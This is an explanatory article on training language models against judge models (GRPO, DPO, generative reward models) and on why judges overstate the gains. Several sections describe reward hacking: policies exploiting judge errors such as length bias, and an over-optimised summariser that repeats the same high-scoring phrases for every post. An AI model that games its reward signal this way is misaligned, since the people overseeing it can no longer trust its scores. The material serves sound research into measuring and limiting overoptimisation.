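# Training a language model against a judge model, and why the judge overrates the gain

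## How a judge's verdict becomes a training reward

A large language model learns in two broad stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large body of text, so it can continue a document. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it may supply the name and then run on into unrelated web text. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant that answers the question and stops. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides post-training into fine-tuning on example answers, fine-tuning on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result.

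Reinforcement learning needs a policy and a reward. The policy is the model being trained. It assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt, and training shifts those probabilities. The reward is a number given to each answer the policy produces. For a maths problem or a piece of code, a program can compute the reward by comparing the answer with a known solution or by running tests. No such program exists for a short story, advice about a quarrel with a landlord, or one turn of a conversation, so developers use a judge, a language model that reads one or more answers and gives a score or a preference. A judge that writes its verdict as text is called a generative reward model when that verdict serves as the training reward.

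Developers of released models usually combine these sources of reward. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model of that name, describes rule-based checkers for logic, instruction following and code, model-based verifiers for science and mathematics, and a generative reward model for tasks without a checkable answer. Some answers can be checked by either a program or a model. In an ablation over 450 training steps, using a model to check scientific and mathematical answers gave results 2.0% better on average than using a standard answer-matching program.

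### From human labels to written verdicts

The reward originally came from people. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games from people's choices between clips of play, and by 2022 OpenAI had used the same idea to train a language model to follow instructions. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. But people cannot label every answer that a policy produces during training, so developers fitted a reward model to the labels they had. This was a language model whose output layer they had replaced with one that returns a single number, the scalar reward. In the fitted model, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depended only on the difference between the two answers' rewards (the Bradley–Terry model).

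Anthropic's Constitutional AI then used a language model for part of the labelling, having it choose between answers according to written principles. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, while a label from a frontier model costs less than a cent. He also offers a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise and more bias. Noise tends to average out over many answers, but bias does not, and a policy can learn to exploit it.

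The next step was to use the labelling model itself as the reward. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, trained a language model on preference data to give its verdict as text, either immediately or after writing out its reasoning. In one of their examples, a user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One answer is "Dolphin and shark", and the other lists three animals in a full sentence. The trained judge writes that the second answer has more detail but that the user wanted two species, and it picks the first.

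### One training step

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a fairly typical set-up. The policy writes eight answers to a prompt, and the judge scores each one from 0 to 9. The training algorithm converts the scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each answer is than the others in its group, and adjusts the policy's weights to make the better answers more probable. The cycle then repeats with new prompts and the updated policy. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps, which took about 120 hours. Judges that reasoned before scoring needed as much hardware as the policy training.

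This is the pointwise form of the reward, in which the judge looks at one answer at a time. Liu and colleagues did not use the single mark that the judge printed. They used the expected score over all possible marks,

$$ s = \sum_{x=0}^{9} x \, p(x), $$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that the judge assigns to mark $x$. If the judge puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8, the reward is 7.4; with 90% on the 7 and 10% on the 8 it is 7.1. Both answers would most likely receive a printed 7, and the expected score keeps them apart.

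In the pairwise form the judge compares answers, and the reward of an answer is the share of the rest of its group that it beats:

$$ r(y_i) = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}[\text{the judge prefers } y_i \text{ to } y_j], $$

with $G$ the number of answers in the group. An answer that beats two of three rivals gets 0.67. Since every comparison has one winner, the average reward of a group is always one half. (Liu and colleagues give it as zero, which is true only after the algorithm has subtracted the mean.) It stays at one half however good or bad the policy becomes, so the pairwise reward cannot show progress. To follow the training, they had to compare the policy's answers with those of a fixed opponent, OpenAI's GPT-4o.

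Developers seem to prefer relative judgments for open-ended tasks, and *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) gives their benefit as its main reason for using a pairwise judge there. But the number of pairs grows quadratically, from 28 for eight answers to 120 for sixteen, which *IRPM* (2026) sets out to avoid. Training with a pairwise judge took Liu and colleagues roughly six times as long as with a pointwise one. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), on an NVIDIA model, describes comparing each answer only with the next one in a ring, so that eight answers need eight comparisons. In each comparison, the judge gives each answer a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and the pair a ranking score from 1 to 6. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) returns to comparing all pairs to get a better signal. *Step 3.5 Flash* compares every answer with one fixed reference answer.

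Developers often also adjust the judge's verdict before it reaches the policy. During the training of Nemotron 3 Nano, responses quickly grew longer, mostly in the reasoning that comes before the final answer and is hidden from the judge. The developers therefore added a bonus for responses that were shorter than the rest of their group, and a further conciseness bonus only for high-quality answers.

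### From scores to advantages

Most of the experiments with group rewards rely on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It takes the group's own average as the standard of comparison. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$ A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}. $$

If four answers score 8, 6, 6 and 4, their mean score is 6. The squared distances from the mean are 4, 0, 0 and 4, which average 2, so the standard deviation is 1.41.

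| Answer | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | +2 | +1.41 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | −2 | −1.41 |

The update makes every token of answer A somewhat more probable and every token of answer D somewhat less probable, while B and C give no push in either direction. All tokens of an answer share its advantage because the verdict covers the whole answer and doesn't show which sentence earned it. GRPO also clips the update, so once a token's probability has moved past a set margin in the desired direction, the push on that token stops until the next batch.

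If the judge had been one point stricter and had given 7, 5, 5 and 3, the advantages and the trained policy would be exactly the same. They would also be the same for 6.2, 6.0, 6.0 and 5.8, because dividing by the standard deviation gives a difference of 0.2 the same effect as a difference of 2. Where small differences between marks are mostly noise, the policy therefore trains on that noise as strongly as it would on real differences. Lambert describes a variant of GRPO that leaves out the division; answer A would then have an advantage of 2 in the first case and 0.2 in the last.

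### Preference pairs and the distance from the starting model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs no scores at all, only pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used it to train story-writing policies. For every prompt the policy writes two fresh stories, and the judge compares them twice, once in each order. The trainer adds up the two verdicts and discards the pair if they cancel, so a judge that simply favours whichever story comes first contributes nothing. (An unreadable verdict counts as zero, which means that a pair can also survive on one valid vote.) The policy then trains on the loss

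$$ -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right). $$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the preferred story, $y^-$ the rejected one, $\pi$ the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\sigma$ the function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the policy raises the probability of the preferred story, relative to the starting model, by more than that of the rejected one. Because the stories come from the current policy, this is online DPO. Offline DPO uses a fixed collection of pairs, so its judge never scores the answers that the policy learns to write during training.

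The constant $\beta$ determines how far the policy can move. Raychev and colleagues mostly set it to 0.02. At that value, doubling the probability of the preferred story and halving that of the rejected one reduces the loss only from 0.693 to 0.679, so most of the pressure to move the policy further remains.

The usual measure of how far the policy has moved from the starting model is the KL divergence, the average over the policy's own answers of $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy comes to favour answers the starting model would rarely produce. Many recipes subtract a multiple of it from the reward to keep the policy near answers on which the reward is still trustworthy. Liu and colleagues left this penalty out by default because they saw no improvement from it.

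### What counts as a gain

Suppose the judge's average mark for the policy's answers to new prompts has risen from 5 to 8. Checking whether the answers have improved by that much requires another measurement. Experiments use five measures, which differ a good deal in what they can establish.

The training judge is the cheapest evaluator and the least independent, because training moved the policy towards whatever that judge rewards. An outside judge is a model that took no part in the training. Liu and colleagues, for instance, had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compare their policies' answers with those of a baseline model on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark of demanding user requests. However, an outside judge may well overrate the same things as the training judge, since both are language models.

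A reference judge, often called a gold-standard judge, is a stronger model whose verdicts an experiment treats as the truth. It labels the data used to train the smaller training judges, and later scores the policies trained against those judges. Researchers can consult it as often as they like, and if a training judge disagrees with it, the training judge is wrong by definition. Raychev and colleagues trained their reference judge on pairs of Reddit stories labeled by readers' votes, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They warn that this agreement does not establish the judge as a measure of writing quality or show that its preferences stay reliable on stories written by a trained policy.

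Human raters are slow, expensive and inconsistent, but for stories and advice the judge is supposed to approximate their preferences. An exact check is a program that compares an answer with a known solution or runs it against tests. It works only on tasks that don't strictly need a judge. Researchers can use these tasks to test a judge by training a model on the judge's verdicts alone and then counting how many of the model's answers are correct.

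Gains are often measured in different units, which makes it hard to tell which is larger. Raychev and colleagues rate policies by Elo, the system that ranks chess players from their results, and fit a separate set of ratings for each judge, so a rating of 800 under two judges does not mean that they agree. Win rates, the share of paired comparisons in which the evaluator prefers one model's answer, are easier to compare if the opponent, the prompts and the treatment of ties are the same. For example, a model with 40 wins, 20 losses and 40 ties has a win rate of 60% if a tie counts as half a win, 67% if ties are excluded, and 40% if only wins count.

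### Level error and gain error

A judge overrates when it reports a larger improvement from before to after training than human raters, a reference judge or an exact check confirm. Write $J_0$ and $J_1$ for the judge's average score before and after training, and $T_0$ and $T_1$ for the score on the trusted yardstick in the same units. The judge's error is $e_0 = J_0 - T_0$ before and $e_1 = J_1 - T_1$ after, and the overrating is

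$$ (J_1 - J_0) - (T_1 - T_0) = e_1 - e_0. $$

The measured gain is the judge's score after training minus its score before, so an error in level, which stays the same throughout training, cancels out. Suppose human raters would give the policy 6 before training and 7 after. A judge that gives 5 and then 6 is too strict both times but still measures the gain correctly. An error in gain changes during training and so distorts the result. A judge that gives 5 and then 8 starts a point too strict and ends a point too lenient, so it measures a gain of 3 where the raters would find 1. A lenient judge doesn't necessarily overrate the gain. One that gives 8 and then 8.5 is too generous both times but measures only half of the real gain.

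Level error does little harm to training because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. The level of a scalar reward model's scores has no meaning anyway, because preferences between answers determine only differences in reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun show. Gain error does matter, and static accuracy, a judge's agreement with given labels on a fixed set of answers, cannot reveal it because it is measured before the policy has begun to change its answers in response to the judge.

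In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, judges that gave a mark without reasoning first ended up awarding most of the policies the maximum of 9. The reference judge's marks for the same policies rose and then fell. With a larger training judge, the fall came later and from a higher peak, but it happened with every size of judge. The error in the gain therefore depends on when one measures it. Early in such a run, the training judge may exaggerate a real improvement, while late in the run it gives near-perfect marks to a policy that the reference judge rates as getting worse.

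## Judges trained to serve as reward models, and the gains they report

A general assistant model can act as a judge when told to compare two answers, but a small one does it poorly. Mahan and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on UltraFeedback, a collection of about 61,000 labelled pairs of answers to general requests. The model agreed with the labels 52% of the time when prompted for an immediate verdict, barely better than chance. It reached 68% when it reasoned first and the majority of 32 verdicts counted. Scalar reward models trained on the same collection reached 73–74%. A language model produced UltraFeedback's labels, so these figures measure how closely a judge reproduces another model's preferences, which may differ from people's.

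Developers train judges to close this gap. The simplest method is supervised training on verdicts. The judge reads the prompt $x$ and two answers, and training raises the probability of the token $v$ that names the labelled winner, by minimising

$$ -\log \pi(v \mid x, y_1, y_2). $$

This is the next-token loss used in pretraining, applied to a single token. Training with it raised the Llama judge to the level of the scalar models, even though the judge still wrote no reasoning.

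### Learning to reason towards a verdict

Preference data usually record which answer won but not why, so they contain no reasoning for a judge to imitate. Mahan and colleagues used a method called the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), in which the judge writes its own reasoning and a verdict for each pair. They kept the attempts whose verdict matched the label, fine-tuned the judge on them, and repeated the process with the new judge. Agreement on UltraFeedback was 67.4%, about the same as without training. One likely reason is that a comparison has only two outcomes, so bad reasoning reaches the right verdict about half the time and passes the filter, whereas it rarely reaches the right answer to a maths problem.

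Mahan and colleagues also used the rejected attempts. They paired reasoning that had led to the wrong verdict with reasoning that had led to the right one, and trained the judge on these pairs by DPO. The judge then scored 73.9% on UltraFeedback and 82% on RewardBench, which has comparisons from chat, safety and reasoning tasks. On RewardBench, the judge trained on bare verdicts scored 79%, and the untrained judge scored 75% or 78% (the paper gives both figures).

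Reasoning helped most on material unlike the training data. In a further experiment, the judges trained on UltraInteract, a collection of maths, code and logic problems. On held-out pairs from that collection, the scalar models scored about 94% and the judge trained by DPO scored about 90%. But on RewardBench's reasoning tasks, the standard scalar model did worse than chance, while the DPO judge reached 87%. This is probably the best argument for generative reward models, because a policy also moves away from its judge's training data as it trains. But RewardBench is a fixed set of answers, none of them written by a policy trained against these judges. Mahan and colleagues trained no policy and left reward hacking to future work.

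A stronger model can also write the reasoning, which makes the training a form of distillation. A Llama judge trained entirely on reasoning by OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 62.6% on UltraFeedback and 70.5% on RewardBench, lower than the untrained judge on both. When GPT-4 supplied only the first round and the judge then trained on its own reasoning, its UltraFeedback score rose from 62.9% to 71.7% over three rounds. Mahan and colleagues suspect that when another model writes the reasoning, the judge learns to imitate reasoning it would not have produced, and falls back on its own untrained reasoning when questions are unfamiliar. This cannot fully explain the mixed results, because when the first round came from the larger Llama 3.1 70B, the judge's RewardBench score fell from 77% to 63% during the later rounds, when it was learning from its own reasoning.

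Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, trained a judge on reasoning from both OpenAI's GPT-4o and the judge itself. GPT-4o compared each labelled pair of answers twice, once in each order. Where it picked the right answer both times, its written judgments became examples for supervised training. For each remaining pair, presumably a harder one, the partly trained judge wrote six judgments, which supplied right and wrong examples for DPO. Each stage used about 20,000 examples. To keep the judge from preferring answers because they were long, they balanced the data so that the better answer was the longer one half the time.

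The finished judge, RISE-Judge-Qwen2.5-32B, scored 92.7% on RewardBench, compared with 86.7% for GPT-4o and 87.0% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Alibaba's assistant built from the same pretrained model. Supervised training alone brought the pretrained model to 87.7%, while DPO alone brought Alibaba's assistant to 91.8%. Most of the advantage over GPT-4o therefore seems to come from DPO's contrast between right and wrong judgments, as it did for Mahan and colleagues.

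### Reinforcement learning on the correct verdict

Judges can also be trained with reinforcement learning. The reward depends only on whether the judge's verdict matches the label, whatever reasoning led to it. This means the verdict can be checked exactly, even when the answers being judged are stories or advice.

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this method for DeepSeek-GRM, a judge built mainly on Google's Gemma-2-27B. For each request the judge first writes a set of principles that a good answer ought to meet. It then writes a critique of every answer and gives each a mark from 1 to 10. The reward for the judge is

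$$ r = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the truly best answer gets the highest mark, with no tie} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases} $$

If there is only one answer to judge, the mark has to equal the label.

The training includes principles because they helped in a trial run on difficult chat comparisons. Plain Gemma chose correctly 59% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 64% with principles it had written itself and to 68% with principles selected from GPT-4o's attempts. The selection relied on the correct answers to keep only principles that had led GPT-4o to the right marks, so the 68% is more of an upper bound than a result to expect in use. GPT-4o gained nothing from its own unselected principles.

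The judge went through supervised training on filtered judgments before reinforcement learning. The trainer sampled three judgments per request, discarded the wrong ones, and dropped the request if all three were right, because it was too easy to be useful for training. When the judge never reached the right verdict, the trainer added the correct answer as a hint. With the hint, the judge sometimes took shortcuts in its critiques, especially on reasoning tasks. The supervised stage also included over a million ordinary instruction examples. Removing them lowered average accuracy across the test sets from 68.8% to 63.3%.

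The reinforcement learning raised this average only from 68.8% to 69.9%. It helped more when DeepSeek-GRM judged the same answers several times and the marks were added. Eight judgments give each answer a total between 8 and 80, which separates answers more finely than one mark out of 10.

| Judge | One sampled judgment | Eight judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised stage only | 67.8% | 69.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 67.9% | 70.6% |
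| The same, with a second model discarding weak judgments | – | 72.0% |

With 32 judgments and the second model, the average rose to 72.8%, slightly above GPT-4o's 71.3%. But repeated judging takes a lot of compute. Liu, Wang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that generative judges were already much less efficient than scalar models of the same size, which hindered their use in large-scale reinforcement learning. They did not train a policy with DeepSeek-GRM.

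*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduced the training data to 22,000 pairs of answers, none of which needed a human label. For 17,000 of the pairs, a language model wrote a distorted version of a real user's request and answered it, and that answer served as the worse answer to the original request. The other 5,000 pairs each contained a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem. The judge, trained from Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters, received a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

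The best-controlled evidence for reinforcement learning is J1's comparison with EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained on the same pairs and from the same starting models, but with two rounds of DPO. On the Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) benchmark, the 70B version of J1 scored 69.6% and EvalPlanner 67.9%. At 8B the difference was larger, 59.8% against 54.1%, and EvalPlanner did slightly worse than the untrained Llama. Whitehouse and colleagues also compare J1 with DeepSeek-GRM, which scored 62.2% on PPE, and attribute part of the difference to their synthetic pairs. This comparison is much weaker because J1 started from a larger model that scored 65.8% before any judge training.

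#### Verdicts that depend on the order of the answers

A pairwise judge may change its verdict when the answers swap places. The untrained 8B Llama did so on 44% of the PPE pairs with a known correct answer. Whitehouse and colleagues tried rewarding the judge only if it was right in both orders, which lowered the share of changed verdicts from 37% to 29% for the 8B judge. They also trained a pointwise version, which cannot have this bias but can give both answers the same score. They trained it on the same pairs and rewarded it when the better answer got the higher score.

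At 70B, the pairwise judge was right in both orders on 61.2% of the pairs, changed its verdict on 21.9%, and was wrong in both orders on the remaining 16.9%. The pointwise judge was right on 65.0%, tied on 13.7%, and was wrong on the remaining 21.3%. Whitehouse and colleagues prefer the pointwise judge by this measure because it is right more often. The choice is less obvious for a training reward, because a trainer can discard changed verdicts, as Raychev and colleagues did for their stories, and a tie gives the policy no training signal. Without changed verdicts and ties, the pairwise judge is right 78% of the time and the pointwise judge 75%. At 8B, the figures are 62% and 59%. However, judging every pair in both orders takes more compute.

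### What the training improves

PPE has two parts. One contains people's choices between answers on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. The other contains answers to problems in fields such as maths, science and programming, where a known solution or a test determines which answer is right. The first part is much closer to the open-ended tasks for which developers need a judge.

| Judge | People's choices | Correct answers |
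|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, untrained | 56.4% | 54.7% |
| J1, 8B | 60.3% | 59.2% |
| Llama 70B, untrained | 65.9% | 65.7% |
| J1, 70B | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B | 64.7% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgments and second model | 67.2% | 63.2% |
| Scalar model on DeepSeek-GRM's data, 27B | 68.3% | 66.7% |

At 70B, training improved J1's recognition of correct answers by seven points but its agreement with people by only 0.4 points, a difference that doesn't show in an average of the two. This makes sense given the training data, where one answer in each pair was wrong or answered a different request. A judge can learn to find such faults without learning which of two decent answers a reader would prefer. The small judge gained about four points on each measure, perhaps because before training it missed faults that people also notice.

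There may also be little left to gain. People disagree about answers, which limits how well any judge can predict a single person's choice. GPT-4o scored 67.1% on this part and DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model, scored 68.0%, so strong models of very different kinds are within a few points of each other. The scalar model in the table scored highest, using a fraction of the compute per verdict. However, it scored only 57.9% on RMB, another reward-model benchmark, where DeepSeek-GRM scored 69.0%.

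These results all measure the improved judge's static accuracy. They don't show whether a policy trained on that judge also gives better answers.

### One judge followed into policy training

Yu and colleagues used RISE-Judge to train a policy, an internal model at TeleAI, the artificial intelligence institute of China Telecom. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the judge compared them in a knockout tournament, which takes 15 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. The two best and the two worst answers formed the pairs for DPO. For comparison, they trained the same starting model on pairs that GPT-4o had labelled.

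The policies were evaluated on AlignBench, a benchmark of Chinese-language requests that uses a model to score answers out of 10. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o gave the scores, and no human raters took part.

| Policy | Overall | Language | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.20 | 7.61 | 7.41 |
| DPO with GPT-4o as judge | 7.40 | 7.95 | 7.68 |
| DPO with RISE-Judge | 7.60 | 7.97 | 7.79 |

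In the overall column, the policy gained 0.40 with RISE-Judge's labels, twice the 0.20 it gained with GPT-4o's. RISE-Judge's advantage is much smaller on the separate scores, at 0.02 for language and 0.11 for reasoning. The overall score is below both of these scores in every row, which is impossible for an average of the two, so either the column is wrong or it includes something else. Averaging language and reasoning gives a gain of about 0.31 with GPT-4o's labels and 0.37 with RISE-Judge's.

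On this reading, both judges improved the policy by a similar amount, even though RISE-Judge was six points more accurate than GPT-4o on RewardBench, a static benchmark. Only one policy was trained with each judge, and there are no error bars, so any difference between the policies could be due to chance.

GPT-4o scored both policies, one of which had trained on GPT-4o's own labels. If GPT-4o overrates policies trained on its labels, that policy had an advantage and still came second, which counts somewhat in favour of RISE-Judge. But RISE-Judge had learned from judgments that GPT-4o wrote and may well have picked up some of its biases, so GPT-4o is not a fully independent judge of either policy. If GPT-4o overrates some feature of an answer, such as a confident tone, both policies could have learned to produce more of it and received higher scores as a result. The gain over the starting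 model is therefore less certain than the order of the two trained policies.

The experiment also cannot show whether RISE-Judge overrated the policy it was used to train, because Yu and colleagues report only GPT-4o's scores, and none from RISE-Judge or from people. They later aim to let a model reward itself, which would remove even the separation between policy and judge that this experiment had.

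### Generative rewards in released models

Released models soon used generative rewards despite the cost that worried Liu, Wang and colleagues. Nemotron 3 Nano, released later in 2025, and Step 3.5 Flash, released in 2026, were both trained partly on a judge's comparisons.

The judge's contribution to such models is hard to determine because a released model's benchmark results reflect the combined effects of several kinds of training. Isolating the judge's effect would require two training runs that differ only in whether they use its verdicts, with the resulting models compared by people or exact checks. The ablation in *Step 3.5 Flash* comes close to this, but only for the model that checks scientific and mathematical answers, where a right answer exists. It does not measure the effect of the generative reward on stories or advice.

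The post-training of a recent DeepSeek model shows how a developer can rely less on judges. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a recipe of supervised training, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and learns from a teacher's predictions for them. DeepSeek introduced no new training algorithm and focused on generating tasks with reference solutions and reward signals, and on environments where an agent's actions can be evaluated efficiently. It attributes essentially all of the observed gains to the scale, variety and verifiability of this material. Because this claim covers the whole pipeline, it can't be used to calculate the gain from any single reward, but it does suggest that DeepSeek gained more from adding tasks with known solutions than from refining the training algorithm.

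## Why a score overstates the gain once it is optimised

The simplest way to optimise a judge's score is best-of-n sampling. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. The policy's weights stay the same, so a short calculation can show how much of the rise in the score is real.

### Choosing the best of sixteen answers

Let $T$ be an answer's true quality and $S = T + E$ the judge's score, where $E$ is the judge's error. Assume $T$ and $E$ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because $E$ has mean 0, the judge is neither too strict nor too lenient on average.

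The judge's static accuracy is how often it ranks two random answers correctly. Let $D$ be the difference between the answers' true qualities and $F$ the difference between the judge's errors on them. The judge ranks the answers by $D + F$, so it gets the order wrong only if $F$ has the opposite sign to $D$ and is larger in size. The signs differ half the time, and $F$ is larger half the time because both differences have the same spread. The judge is therefore wrong on 25% of pairs and right on 75%, about the accuracy that Mahan and colleagues' DPO-trained judge reached on UltraFeedback.

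Now the policy writes 16 answers. The variances of $T$ and $E$ add up to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.77 on average, which puts the highest score at

$$ 1.77 \times 1.41 = 2.50. $$

Quality and error enter the score in the same way, so on average each makes up half of the chosen answer's score. That answer has a true quality of 1.25 and an error of 1.25 in its favour. A random answer averages 0 on both, so the gain in judge score is 2.5 when the real gain is 1.25. The judge's errors still average zero over all the answers, but an answer is more likely to come first if the judge overrates it.

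Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general rule. When quality and error both average zero, the expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is

$$ \mathbb{E}[T \mid S = s] = s \, \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T) + \mathrm{Var}(E)}. $$

The fraction is the real share of the gain, and it does not depend on the number of answers. With the best of 1,000, the score rises by 4.6 and quality by 2.3. The share does depend on the judge's accuracy $p$ on random pairs. If $\rho$ is the correlation between score and quality, then

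$$ p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}, \qquad \text{real share} = \rho^2 = \sin^2\!\big(\pi(p - \tfrac{1}{2})\big). $$

For the best of 16 answers, this gives:

| Accuracy on random pairs | Gain in score | Gain in quality | Share of the gain that is error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5.71 | 0.55 | 90% |
| 70% | 3.00 | 1.04 | 65% |
| 75% | 2.50 | 1.25 | 50% |
| 80% | 2.18 | 1.43 | 35% |
| 90% | 1.86 | 1.68 | 10% |

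Training against the least accurate judge gives the largest reported gain but the smallest actual gain. The overstatement depends on taking the scores at face value. If the developer halved every score from the 75% judge, the same answers would win and the reported gain would be correct.

Win rates cannot be rescaled like this, but they also overstate the gain. The 75% judge prefers the best of 16 answers to a fresh random answer 94% of the time (16 times in 17), while the chosen answer is really better about 83% of the time. Two random answers would each win 50% of the time, so the judged gain is 44 points and the real gain is 33. Error makes up a quarter of the gain in win rate instead of half, although the judge and the answers are the same.

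### Errors that a policy can learn

In best-of-n sampling, the developer reports the same score that selected the answer. Developers usually test a trained policy on new answers to new prompts, so only errors that recur there can inflate the result. A judge that samples its reasoning may give the same answer a different score the second time, and this part of the error averages out. If it accounts for half of the error variance in the example, the chosen answer's average score drops from 2.50 to 1.87 when the judge scores it again. The answer's quality is still 1.25, so error now makes up a third of the gain, down from half.

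The rest of the error depends on the answer itself. A policy can learn this error only if it is correlated with something the policy can reproduce on other prompts, such as length or a confident tone. The same limit applies to real quality, so the one-half is a useful benchmark for a trained policy, but not a forecast. Error will make up more than half of the gain if the judge's mistakes are easier to learn than real quality, and less if they are harder.

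Developers can add more selection error when they choose among versions of a policy. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to loops that adopt the candidate change with the best measured result out of several. It also considers a single change that lowers performance by one point, measured with a random error whose standard deviation is one point. The error averages zero over all measurements, but if the loop accepts the change only when it appears to help, the error in those cases averages 1.53 points. An accepted change therefore appears, on average, to gain about half a point when it actually loses one.

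### How training changes the judge's errors

In the calculation so far, a higher score always means higher expected true quality, however many answers the judge chooses from. Gao and colleagues point out that this calculation cannot explain their experiments, in which quality, as measured by the reference judge, first rose and then fell.

The score probably overstates the gain because the judge's error depends on the kind of answer, and training changes the answers. Suppose that a judge learned from short answers, among which the longer ones were better, and that it adds a point for every extra paragraph. Suppose also that $x$ extra paragraphs actually add $x - x^2/4$ points. One extra paragraph is worth 0.75 points, so the judge is nearly right. Two are worth 1 point but the judge adds 2, and four are worth nothing but the judge adds 4. A policy trained on this judge keeps adding paragraphs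 because its score keeps rising, although its answers get worse after the second extra one.

A static test on the starting model's answers can measure selection error, because that error is already present among them. The shift in the judge's errors appears on answers the starting model rarely writes, so a judge with a small selection error can still fail badly later in training.

### What people thought of over-optimised summaries

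Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues measured the decline using human evaluators in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Their policies summarised Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They fitted a scalar reward model to people's choices between summaries, then trained the policies on it with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm related to GRPO.

"Learning to summarize from human feedback" tested how far the reward could be optimised by training several policies against an earlier version of its reward model, with KL penalties ranging from strong to weak. Labellers then compared the policies' summaries with the ones posters had written for their own posts. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, people preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with people's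 choices.

At a KL divergence of 250, the policy wrote nearly the same summary for every post, though each summary still gave the rough gist. It used "stubbornly" and "despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" for both a landlord who had not repaired a fridge and a roommate who kept someone's rent, and followed them with a rude plea for help. The reward model presumably scored these phrases highly whatever the post was about, so the policy could exploit the same error in every summary. Best-of-n sampling would need about $10^{109}$ answers to reach the same KL divergence.

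The final policies stopped at a KL divergence of 14 to 18, and their gains were real. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to those the original authors wrote 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger with only supervised training. Some of the improvement came from length, and controlling for it lowered the final policies' preference rates by about five points.

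The reward model was biased towards longer summaries. When labellers improved a summary by making it longer, the larger reward model and other people both preferred the improved version 89% of the time. When labellers improved a summary by making it shorter, the reward model preferred the improved version only 66% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues also compared pairs of summaries by the same policy. Their larger reward model agreed with labellers on 70% of pairs from the supervised policy and 62% of pairs from the trained policy. Labellers' agreement with each other fell as well, from 71% to 60%, so the trained policy's summaries may have been harder to tell apart. That would lower the judge's accuracy even if its errors stayed the same, so the drop need not mean that the judge got worse as the policy moved away from the starting model. In the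 earlier example, halving the spread of true quality lowers accuracy from 75% to 65% and the real share of the gain from a half to a fifth.

### Curves for the rise and the fall

Human labels were too expensive for measuring whole curves, so Gao and colleagues used a reference judge instead. The judge was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's earlier work on following instructions, and it labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained scalar reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each reward model, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO.

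Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence and $R$ the rise in the reference judge's score. The curves that fitted best were

$$ R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d), $$

with separate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method and reward model. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so $d$ is 1.35 for the best of 16 answers. The coefficient $\alpha$ determines how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ how strongly the curve bends down. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and takes 2.7 times that distance to return to zero.

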